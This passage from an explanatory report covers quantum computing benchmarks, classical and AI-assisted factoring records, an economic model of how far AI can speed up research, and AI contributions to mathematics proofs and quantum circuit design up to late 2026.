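|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 204 | 310,000 |
| Helios, physical qubits | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios, logical qubits | 40 | 4.9 |
| Factoring a 2048-bit number in five days | 250 million | 5,700 |
| Calculating an energy of FeMoco in five days | 340 million | 800 |

Error correction made Helios worse on this test. The team used a small, simple code, and the benchmark relies on operations that take few resources on physical qubits but many on logical ones. But machines without error correction can't improve much further, and Proctor and colleagues would be surprised to see one get far beyond 10,000 operations.

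If progress continues at its past rate, quantum computers will be able to solve the two useful problems between 2050 and 2070. Some companies and agencies plan to have useful machines in the early 2030s, which would require progress four times as fast. That pace is conceivable because the past rate comes from machines without error correction, and error correction improves reliability much faster once it works well. Even so, machines would have to grow from about a hundred physical qubits to hundreds of thousands in less than ten years.

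### A quantum lead that lasted weeks

On July 30, 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a calculation on 70 logical qubits that they said classical computers could not practically do. The university's *IBM, UChicago demonstrate ‘quantum advantage,’ outperforming traditional computers with a quantum computer* reports that the calculation took about 15 minutes. The task, producing random strings of bits with a particular pattern of probabilities, has no practical use but is supposed to be very hard for classical computers.

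In August, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026) reported calculating the exact probabilities of the strings that IBM had published, in 37 minutes on 256 H100 GPUs. IBM had arranged its qubits in a line, which let Manabe and colleagues work along the line from one end to the other instead of following the calculation forward in time. This needed far less memory than IBM had estimated. The work divides into independent jobs, so about 600 GPUs could have finished as quickly as the quantum computer.

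IBM then joined the ends of the line of qubits to form a ring. The revised paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), describes a calculation on the ring's 64 qubits, with 12 more to detect errors. Manabe and colleagues say their method can't handle this calculation. The quantum computer may well keep its lead this time, though Martiel and colleagues expect classical methods to improve.

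The "logical qubits" in this experiment are weaker than those in Quantinuum's. IBM's computer detected errors without correcting them, and the team threw away any run with a detected error, keeping about one in 2,600. Longer calculations would have more errors and leave fewer usable runs, so this approach can't be scaled up indefinitely.

*Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025) describes an earlier quantum simulation of a magnetic material that was too large for brute-force classical methods. Other researchers later reproduced it on a classical computer by making better use of the problem's structure.

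### The factoring records

Factoring is a good test of how much such classical improvements matter when the quantum speedup is exponential. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reported that a French and American team had factored an 829-bit number that year, using 2,700 core-years of computing. Nobody publicly beat that record until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number.

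Lu used the number field sieve, the same algorithm as the 2020 team. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), Cognition's Devin coding agents helped adapt existing software to GPUs and tune it. The most expensive stage became about ten times cheaper. The whole calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with the help of Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

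The running time of the number field sieve grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to be factored. By this formula, 896 bits takes about seven times as much work as 829. A quantum computer would need only about a quarter more operations for the larger number, even if its work grows with the cube of the number of bits. So AI agents and GPUs have made classical factoring much cheaper without making it much harder for a future quantum computer to win.

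Factoring a 2048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. Chips that improved by 40% a year would need about 70 years to make up the difference. A new classical algorithm could change this, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard. In November 2026 Google published a paper by its AI system Cogentic that, if its proof is correct, improves on a 1992 guarantee about factoring time. But Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) explains that the number field sieve, a factoring algorithm, already seemed to run about that fast in practice. The same month, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA, the encryption system based on factoring. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) found nothing to support them in the paper Anthropic released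 on November 30.

Quantum computers have factored only tiny numbers. According to Choi and colleagues, the record as of 2019 was a 40-bit number, and even that needed a lot of classical computation. An ordinary laptop factors a number that size in a fraction of a second. Some experimenters have also simplified their quantum circuits in ways that required knowing the factors beforehand.

Small factoring results are a poor guide to progress in quantum computing, so the gap between 40 bits and 896 bits doesn't show that quantum computers are hopelessly behind. If we scale down from 2048 bits by the cube rule, a genuine 40-bit factoring would take about 5,000 demanding operations, more than any machine in Proctor and colleagues' benchmark can perform. Engineers may therefore make a great deal of progress on error correction while the factoring record stays the same.

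Once error correction works well, the record could rise very quickly. A 2048-bit number needs about 134,000 times as many operations as a 40-bit one, and about 50 times as many logical qubits. If each increase in code distance makes errors 12 times rarer, seven increases are enough to cover both. The builders would still have to make all those extra qubits, which may be the hardest part. (Estimates of how many they need have been falling, partly because of AI.)

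### Why machine learning is a poor fit

Factoring starts with a single number, but machine learning usually starts with an enormous amount of data, which is a serious problem for a quantum computer. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their future machine could read a billion bits a second, a ten-thousandth of what an existing GPU can. It would take about two minutes to read a language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, which the GPU could read in about a hundredth of a second. Its 10,000 logical qubits couldn't store all those weights, so it might have to read them again for every word it wrote.

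Getting results out of a quantum computer is also difficult. A quantum algorithm from 2009 solves some large systems of linear equations exponentially faster than classical methods, and much of machine learning is linear algebra. But the algorithm leaves its answer in the state of the qubits, and each measurement reveals only a little of it. Reading out a solution with a million entries takes at least about a million runs, which cancels the speedup. The algorithm is useful if somebody wants only a summary of the solution and the equations come from a short formula.

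Some quantum speedups in machine learning have turned out not to need a quantum computer. One quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers seemed exponentially faster than any classical method, but it assumed the data was already stored in a form the quantum computer could load quickly. In 2018 Ewin Tang showed that a classical computer with similarly convenient access to the data could do nearly as well by sampling the most important entries. Researchers then found classical versions of several other quantum algorithms, a process called dequantization. Sevilla thought these results had reduced enthusiasm for quantum machine learning. The classical versions don't cover every case and can be slow in practice, but they suggest that much of the apparent speedup came from the assumption about loading.

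Sevilla expected the remaining speedups, which are quadratic, to act like extra compute for AI, because training involves a lot of searching and optimisation. He was unsure whether they would be worthwhile given the overhead. Hoefler and colleagues' figures suggest they wouldn't be, and their paper lists many current approaches to quantum machine learning as likely dead ends.

Sevilla also noted that the brain doesn't seem to use quantum speedups. This suggests that general intelligence doesn't require them, though it is weak evidence about what machines could do.

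### How quantum computers could still help AI

The strongest argument that quantum computers could help AI starts with chemistry and materials science, which Hoefler and colleagues consider their most promising uses. Simulating a molecule needs little input, just the types and positions of some atoms, and the answer may be a single energy. The speedup can also be exponential. Sevilla and Moreno considered an indirect route, in which quantum computers could lead to better materials for chips or memory. Those materials would help even language models that never use a quantum computer.

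An AI model of chemistry could also learn from quantum simulations, as *Position* proposed. They would supply little data at first. At the FeMoco target of five days per energy calculation, a machine would produce 73 energies a year, while AI developers are used to billions of training examples. Simpler molecules would take less time, and a few very accurate energies might be enough to correct a model already trained on many approximate ones.

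Somebody may also discover a better quantum algorithm for training. Hoefler and colleagues cite a proof that speedups on problems without any special structure can be at most quartic, but a quartic speedup would be enough, because it would allow millions of operations per check. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) describes a different kind of advantage, in which a quantum computer can efficiently cool a quantum system to a state where no small change lowers its energy. Classical computers can't do this efficiently if a widely held conjecture is true. Training a neural network is also a search for a low point, but that point depends on all the training data, so the loading problem would remain.

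Faster error correction would help too. For a quadratic speedup, making C ten times smaller makes the crossover 100 times smaller. To reduce C from 10¹⁰ to 10⁶ this way, error correction would have to become 10,000 times faster relative to classical chips, which are themselves improving.

Chemistry therefore looks like the most plausible way for quantum computers to speed up AI, but it will probably take a while. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that the first practical uses will need between a million and a billion operations, and that quantum chemistry and materials science will need between a billion and a trillion. Even if a machine that can run that many operations is ready in the early 2030s, chipmakers would need more years to turn a new material into a product. The material might also not be widely adopted, just as gallium arsenide didn't replace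 silicon in most computers despite being faster.

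## How much can AI speed up research in another field?

AI may finish one part of a research project in minutes while the other parts take as long as before. Quantum computers have the same limitation. If one finds a better material for chips, chipmakers still need years to turn it into a product.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model to quantify how much AI can speed up research. (He is not the Jones who worked with Bloom on falling research productivity.) The model treats research as a large set of tasks, such as designing an experiment, running it and analysing the results. People can do all the tasks and machines can do some of them. "Machines" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory splits a fixed budget between the tasks in whatever way gives the fastest progress, and uses a machine only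 where it does the work more cheaply than a person.

How much AI helps depends on the share of tasks machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and a number θ (theta), which measures how badly a slow task holds back the rest.

### Averages and bottlenecks

Overall progress in the model is a kind of average of the output on each task, and θ determines which kind. For n equally important tasks with outputs r₁ to rₙ, progress is proportional to

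((r₁^θ + … + rₙ^θ) ÷ n)^(1/θ)

Suppose a project has two tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI then improves one of them enormously:

| θ | Kind of average | One task 100 times better | One task infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 | No limit |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 | No limit |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 1 | 1 |

If a project's rate of progress is the harmonic average of the rates of its parts, making half of the project infinitely fast only doubles the overall rate. Jones (2026) summarized this as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

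Exam scores are averages, so an AI system that gets 98% of the answers right has done very well. But a rocket won't fly if 2% of its critical parts fail. High test scores can therefore make AI look more useful for research than it is.

θ is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution (ε) from the theory of directed technical change, since θ = (ε − 1)/ε. A θ of −1 means an elasticity of 0.5, so research tasks are complements, like GPUs and memory.

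### How much faster could research go?

Jones mostly uses θ = −1 and assumes that a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, which roughly matches US and OECD statistics. Under these assumptions, research would go 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely good at everything they already do.

The figure is the product of two gains. The laboratory no longer has to spend a third of its budget on those tasks, so it can spend 1.5 times as much on the other tasks. The machine tasks also no longer lower the harmonic average, which gives another factor of 1.5.

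Even 2.25 is probably too high for AI alone, because much of the non-labour spending pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, making it infinitely good at them speeds up research by a factor of 1.44.

Research can go much faster if machines also take over work that people do now. Suppose machines become infinitely good and people keep a fraction ρ (rho) of their present tasks. If s is the share of spending that goes on machines today, the ceiling on the speed-up is

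1 ÷ (ρ × (1 − s))^(1 − 1/θ)

When θ is −1 the exponent is 2. If machines take over 25% of human tasks, ρ is 0.75, and 0.75 × ⅔ is one half, so the ceiling is 4. If they take over 90%, ρ × ⅔ is one fifteenth, and the ceiling is 15², or 225. Here is the same calculation for other values of θ:

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | θ = −0.5 | θ = −1 | θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
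| 25% | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 27 | 9 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 3,375 | 225 | 58 |

These figures are upper limits, and real machines would fall well short of them. If machines did half of all tasks at the start, then took on 90% of the tasks people still did and became ten times as productive, research would go about 14 times as fast, compared with an upper limit of 225 times.

Jones focuses on a tenfold speed-up because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by a factor of about 10 to 20. At θ = −1, a tenfold gain is impossible, however productive the machines are, until they take over about half of human research tasks (53% by the formula). Beyond that point, the productivity they need falls as they take over more tasks, from about 100 times the current level at 60% of tasks to about ten times at 80%.

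All these figures are for the initial speed-up. If later discoveries are harder to make, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips, a burst of progress uses up some of the easier ones and the gain shrinks over time.

### Is θ really close to −1?

The main evidence is a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They estimated which kind of average best described how research output varied with the people who contributed to it. Their estimate of θ was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1.

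The same average appears in computing as Amdahl's law, which gives the speed of a whole system from the speeds of its parts. If one step takes half of a program's running time, making that step instantaneous makes the program only twice as fast.

History also suggests that research has strong bottlenecks. A computer can run a regression on a million observations in a few seconds, and Jones reckons that doing it by hand would take him his whole life. Economists spend a lot of their time on this sort of analysis, but Jones doesn't think economics now advances ten times as fast as it did before statistical software, though he admits that this is hard to measure.

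The 2019 estimate is based on differences in ability between human researchers, but the model applies it to machines that become infinitely good, which is far outside that range. An error in θ would matter because a tenfold gain requires machines to take over about 30% of human tasks if θ is −0.5, but about 68% if it is −2. Jones suggests measuring θ directly, by varying the inputs to each task in an experiment and seeing how the result changes.

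### Which fields should gain most?

When θ is −1, the ceiling depends on one number, the share of present research spending that goes on tasks AI can't do. Divide 1 by the square of that share and the result is the largest possible speed-up. Here are some invented shares for four fields:

| Field | Share of spending on tasks AI can't do | Ceiling on speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 5% | 400 |
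| Software | 15% | 44 |
| Quantum and chip hardware | 50% | 4 |
| Drug development | 70% | 2 |

The numbers are guesses, but the ranking is right as long as the shares are in the right order. A mathematician can do nearly everything on paper or a computer, including checking the proof. Programmers also work on computers, but they have to find out what users want and whether the program works in real use. Hardware physicists can design a device on a computer, but then they have to make it, often cool it, and measure it. Drug developers test each candidate on cells, then animals, then people, and the tests on people can take years.

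The order of the bottom two is uncertain. Jones lists both particle physics and drug development as fields that AI might speed up only modestly, and a large particle accelerator takes longer to build than most drugs take to test.

The ceilings at the top of the table are also much less certain than those at the bottom. If the share for mathematics is 10% rather than 5%, its ceiling falls from 400 to 100. If the share for drugs is 60% rather than 70%, its ceiling rises only from 2 to 2.8. So it is very hard to estimate how far AI could speed up mathematics, but fairly safe to say that a field with a lot of unavoidable laboratory work won't speed up a hundredfold.

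### A different ranking

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect AI to help most in fields with plenty of data, such as biology, and less in theoretical physics and the more conceptual parts of mathematics. They think AI is good at searching a huge number of combinations when it has a clear goal and enough examples to learn from. Predicting protein structures is this kind of problem, but the search for a new law of physics may have to start from a few puzzling observations and a good guess.

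This ranking differs from the one above mainly because Agrawal and colleagues assume a weaker AI. Their working assumption is that science will still need human judgement for the next ten years or so. If they are right, mathematicians' own judgement is a bottleneck, and the share of mathematics that AI can't do is much larger than 5%. But the results AI has produced in mathematics since they wrote in March 2026 count against that assumption.

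They also combine the parts of research differently. They divide a project into four stages and multiply:

research productivity = question-finding × idea-finding × design × testing

If a project's productivity is the product of its stages' productivities, a hundredfold improvement in one stage makes the whole project a hundred times as productive, even if the other stages don't change. This makes sense for some projects, though it is far more generous than a harmonic average. Suppose chemists are looking for a molecule that binds to a certain protein, and one candidate in 1,000 works. They have to test about 1,000 candidates on average. If an AI model suggests better candidates, of which one in ten works, they need only about ten tests, so AI saves 99% of the laboratory work without doing any of it.

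Once the AI gets nearly every candidate right, it can't reduce testing much further, because the chemists still have to do one test. That leaves enormous room for improvement in early drug screening, but much less in the final trial in patients, which a company hopes to run only once.

### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is far more optimistic about biology. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much and how soon being smarter helps with a given task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, extra intelligence does little for a biologist who is waiting for cells to grow.

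Amodei still predicts that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a definition he repeated later in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of them are new tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Some of the discoveries could also have come much earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

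The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks. Some of those 25 years may have been spent learning things that gene editing depended on, which a cleverer scientist in 1990 would also have had to learn. A new tool also comes near the start of the work, and doctors can't use a treatment based on it until the treatment has been tested on patients.

Amodei's answer to the last point is that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge numbers of patients to detect the benefit. The required number falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, though that case is unusually favourable because the disease was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare. A more effective drug also doesn't shorten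 the wait for side effects that take ten years to appear.

Amodei predicts a roughly tenfold speed-up. With θ at −1, that requires the tasks AI can't do to make up less than 32% of present spending, even if AI is infinitely good at the rest. So he and Jones disagree about how much of biology AI can take over or make unnecessary, not about whether bottlenecks exist. Amodei imagines a virtual biologist that plans experiments, invents methods and controls laboratory robots, or tells people what to do. But if people still do the laboratory work, their time remains part of the cost.

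A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, thought Amodei was too cautious because he gave no reason for AI to stop improving at about the level of the best humans. In Jones's model, however, improving machines has a limited effect if they take over no new tasks. Making them 100 times as productive speeds up research by a factor of 2.04, and making them infinitely productive raises that only to 2.25. To speed up research further, smarter AI would have to find ways to do, or avoid, the tasks that people do now.

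### Ways around a bottleneck

One way to speed up research further is to reorganise the work. Jones keeps the list of tasks fixed, but scientists can change it. Agrawal and colleagues discuss a comparison with factories. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, when they changed their factories' layout to suit electricity. Scientists who use AI to write the same papers faster may be at that first stage.

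Reorganising can create work as well as remove it. After AlphaFold appeared, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions, according to a 2024 study cited by Agrawal and colleagues. In particle physics, computers took over an enormous amount of calculation, but people still do a large share of the important tasks.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Amodei hopes for computer or cell models that predict what a drug will do in people, so that companies run fewer trials that fail. But researchers need to know enough about the body to build an accurate model, and that knowledge comes from experiments.

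Simulations can also mislead. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to train a model that searches for materials to capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics questioned how well its candidates would bind carbon dioxide. One of the researchers replied that they had been trying out methods and had not set out to identify new materials conclusively. Chemists would have to make the materials to find out how well they work.

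Robots could run laboratories, and some already make and test new materials with little human help. In Jones's model, this moves tasks from people to machines, as a tenfold speed-up requires, but the robots have to be much cheaper than people for the same work. If machines do half of all research tasks with a third of the research budget, and then take over the other half with the same cost advantage, research goes 2.25 times as fast. If the robots cost as much as the people they replace, research doesn't speed up. Robots can also work all night, but they still have to wait for bacteria to grow.

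The simplest way to get past the ceiling is to spend more. Progress in the model is proportional to spending, so a field with a ceiling of 2.25 could reach a tenfold speed-up by also spending about 4.4 times as much. Investors might well pay for that, since each dollar would buy more progress than before. But Jones assumes that prices and wages stay the same. If every drug company wanted four times as many trials, they would compete for doctors, laboratory space and suitable patients, and each trial would cost more.

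Extra money can also pay for ten five-year trials at once, but it can't make one of them finish in six months. Some experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished, so they can't all run at the same time. These delays are why Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, though he is open to the idea of 1,000 years' worth in five to ten.

### The double bottleneck

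Faster research in one field doesn't speed up the whole economy by the same amount, because slow fields hold back the economy just as slow tasks hold back a field. Jones calls this the double bottleneck.

The economist William Baumol described the second part in the 1960s. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates it with an economy that produces only articles and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times as productive, the economy may only double in size, because people still want buildings and an article is no substitute for one. (This is the harmonic average again, which gives 1.98 for 1 and 100.)

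The effect gets stronger over time. Suppose productivity grows at 2% a year in two equally important halves of the economy. AI then speeds up research tenfold in one half and by a factor of 1.5 in the other, raising their productivity growth to 20% and 3% a year. If total output is the harmonic average of the two, it grows by about 11% in the first year, but by an average of only 6.4% a year over the first 20 years and 3.2% over the next 20. By then the fast half produces so much, so cheaply, that further improvement there adds little to total output, and the economy grows at about the pace of the slow half.

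Firms also have to turn ideas into growth, which is a further obstacle. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues using more than four decades of data on US firms. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per dollar of research as they used to, and that ideas still help firms grow about as much as before. Growth has slowed because of something that affects all firms, whether or not they have new ideas. EIG suggests the causes are slower growth in the number of workers, slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, and lobbying by large companies. If that is right, a large increase in ideas from AI could produce less growth than Jones's figures for research alone imply.

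Fort and colleagues found that ideas have not become harder to get, while Bloom and colleagues found that they have. The results may differ because the two groups measured different things. A firm can get more patents per dollar even as each percentage improvement in its product takes more work.

Even a small speed-up would matter a great deal if it lasted. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year makes people about 15 times richer over 150 years. If AI multiplied that growth rate by 1.44, to 2.6% a year, people would be about 47 times richer after the same period.

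## What has AI done so far for mathematics, quantum computing, chip design and medicine?

If Jones's model is right that AI helps most in fields with little physical work, mathematics should have gained a great deal by now and medicine much less, with quantum computing and chip design in between. The most important test in each field is whether the end product (a proof, a working machine, an approved drug) arrives sooner.

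### Mathematics

In late 2025, AI was good at competition problems and at improving known answers. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Another system, AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to write many programs, then repeatedly builds on the best ones. On 67 research problems, it matched the best known answer on most and beat it on some. One mathematician compared AI to a bright graduate student and thought it might reach postdoctoral level within a few years.

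Progress was much faster than that. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten open problems. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow, in September and released 706 results at once in October.

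Mathematicians were already close to a solution on Navier–Stokes. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that, hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster described progress he and Levent Alpöge had made using an approach that two other mathematicians had started. AI may have brought the solution forward by months rather than decades.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, looked much further from a solution. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. Under the hypothesis, every zero has a real part of exactly one half, apart from some well-understood exceptions. There are infinitely many zeros, so checking them one at a time can't prove it.

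Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 after working with Claude for about six weeks. He steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof uses a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and Claude suggested how long to make the chain. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admitted that he hadn't mastered some of the mathematics. Three months earlier, Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a smaller result about the zeta function, which Anthropic published.

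Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to check by reading. Lean is a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows logically. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which took about a day. The formal statement of the hypothesis had to be correct, and experts had already vetted it. The 175,187 files had to compile without errors. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the vetted statement, and several proof checkers accepted the whole proof.

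A Lean checker can check Claude's work without circularity because it follows fixed rules, whereas Claude is statistical and makes mistakes. Programmers have also written the checker in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 9 to 24 years earlier than predicted. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Tao and the forecasters may have underestimated people, though. Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on a proof without AI for more than a decade, released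 a draft of about 940 pages on the same day as the AI-assisted proof, but it still has gaps.

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and AI has helped less with that so far. Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone who studied 100 lines a day would need about 466 years to read the original 17 million lines. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has since compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, which would take about two years at the same pace.

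### Redesigning quantum circuits

A quantum program is a circuit, meaning a sequence of operations on qubits, and researchers can design one without owning a quantum computer. They usually judge how demanding a circuit is by counting its logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and it takes a lot of resources to run on a machine with error correction.

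In an October 2026 study by Anthropic and researchers from Harvard and the quantum computing company QuEra, Claude Mythos 5 redesigned eight quantum routines. Claude repeatedly revised each circuit to lower its score, which was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates. According to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*, seven of the eight designs used fewer qubits and fewer gates than the best published ones.

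The combined savings in qubits and gates ranged from 4.1-fold for a chemistry routine to more than 9,100-fold for a decoder used in an optimisation algorithm. The decoder's qubit count fell from about 190,000 to 2,395, a factor of 79, so its gate count must have fallen by a factor of about 115.

The size of a saving depends partly on how hard people had tried before. Chemistry circuits had already had a lot of attention. Over eight years, many research groups cut the Toffoli gates needed to simulate the enzyme part FeMoco from about 50 trillion to 340 million. That is about 4.4-fold a year, so Claude's 4.1-fold saving is worth roughly one year of the earlier progress. (This is a loose comparison, because the 4.1 counts qubits as well as gates.)

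One of the hardest tasks was adding points on an elliptic curve. A quantum computer can't erase its intermediate results, because that could damage the answer. It has to reverse the steps that produced them, which normally means keeping a record of every choice. Tuổi Trẻ's *Claude giúp máy tính lượng tử giảm hàng triệu cổng tính toán* (2026) compares this to noting every turn in a maze. In a 53-hour run with a few prompts from people, Claude found a way to work out each choice from the numbers that remained. Its first rules worked for small numbers but failed at 256 bits, the size the task required, so it had to find better ones.

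| Design for adding points | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 838 | 69.53 million | 58.3 billion |
| Claude | 935 | 4.01 million | 3.7 billion |
| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |

The much-quoted 17-fold reduction in gates is relative to the first design. Schrottenloher's earlier design still scores best of the three on the study's own measure, but it needs 511 more logical qubits than Claude's.

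Some savings also come from accepting occasional failures. In one decoder, Claude reserved 19 temporary qubits instead of the 665 needed in the worst case. According to Eurasia Review, about one run in 10,000 would then fail.

### Testing the circuits

A search like this needs a quick test, but quantum circuits are generally very hard to test. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues at Google explain in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026) that an ordinary computer can't check an arbitrary circuit with more than about 40 qubits. But many of the parts of quantum algorithms that use the most resources do ordinary arithmetic, so a computer can test them on one input at a time, much as it would any other program. If a circuit passes 10,240 random tests, it almost certainly fails on less than 1% of inputs.

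Researchers often used to spend months optimising one of these parts by hand. After a test program for elliptic-curve circuits became public in March 2026, somebody turned it into an open contest. More than 100 people took part, most with no background in quantum computing. They used AI coding agents to cut the number of Toffoli gates roughly in half.

Random tests can still miss rare failures, so *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) uses teams of AI agents to prove in Lean that a program is correct and that its resource use matches their claims. An independent verifier then checks each proof.

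In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues used a language model to redesign the circuit for factoring a 2048-bit number, in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*. A leading design from 2025 needed 1,435 logical qubits and 6.4 billion Toffoli gates. (The figures given earlier, 1,399 qubits and about 700 million operations, leave out 36 temporary qubits and count only one of about nine runs.) The 2025 design does arithmetic with roughly 20,000 small primes in turn, with a separate table lookup for each.

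The new design shares each lookup among as many as 24 primes. One version needs 978 million gates, about 6.5 times fewer, but 2,433 logical qubits. Some of its registers could overflow, with a probability of around one in 10 billion. Random tests would almost never detect this, so the team calculated a mathematical limit on the risk instead.

### Estimates of the qubits needed to break RSA

Researchers have also reduced the estimated number of physical qubits that factoring a 2048-bit number would take. The last column shows how long builders would need to get there from the 98 qubits of Quantinuum's Helios if they doubled the number every year:

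| Date of estimate | Physical qubits | Years of doubling from 98 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 billion | 23 |
| 2019 | 20 million | 18 |
| 2025 | 1 million | 13 |
| 2026 | under 100,000 | 10 |
| October 2026 | about 72,000 | 9.5 |

People seem to have made nearly all of these reductions without AI. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* attributes the fall from 20 million to 1 million qubits to better error correction and an approximate method of arithmetic that three researchers published in 2024. The 2026 estimates use LDPC codes, a more compact kind of error correction. AI has mainly reduced the number of gates. In Li and colleagues' work, the minimum number of logical qubits fell only from 1,323 to 1,306.

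Fewer gates make the calculation faster but don't shrink the machine much. The number of chances for an error is roughly the number of qubits times the number of gates, and Li and colleagues cut the lowest value of this product by 70%. If each increase in code distance makes errors 12 times rarer, as on Helios, the cut has about the same effect as half of one increase.

The estimates are also falling faster than anyone can build machines that meet them. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, the theorist Scott Aaronson found the 100,000 figure plausible but warned that LDPC codes are harder to engineer because they require measurements that link distant qubits. This is a particular problem for superconducting qubits. He didn't know how much sooner the new estimate would make code-breaking possible, and wondered if it might be a few months.

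Trapped-ion machines such as Helios can link distant qubits more easily, but they are slow. Lupa.cz's *Kvantové počítače* describes the 72,000-qubit estimate, in which the calculation takes 3.7 days, with about four microseconds to decode each round of error correction. If Helios's rounds take about a thousand times as long, a machine at that speed would need roughly ten years.

### AI in the quantum laboratory

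AI has also done some useful work on the hardware. QuEra holds atoms in place with lasers whose frequency must stay extremely steady. If a laser drifts, the calculation stops, and a specialist needs five to ten minutes to fix the laser. Four specialists had spent three weeks writing a repair program, but it could handle only the faults they had foreseen.

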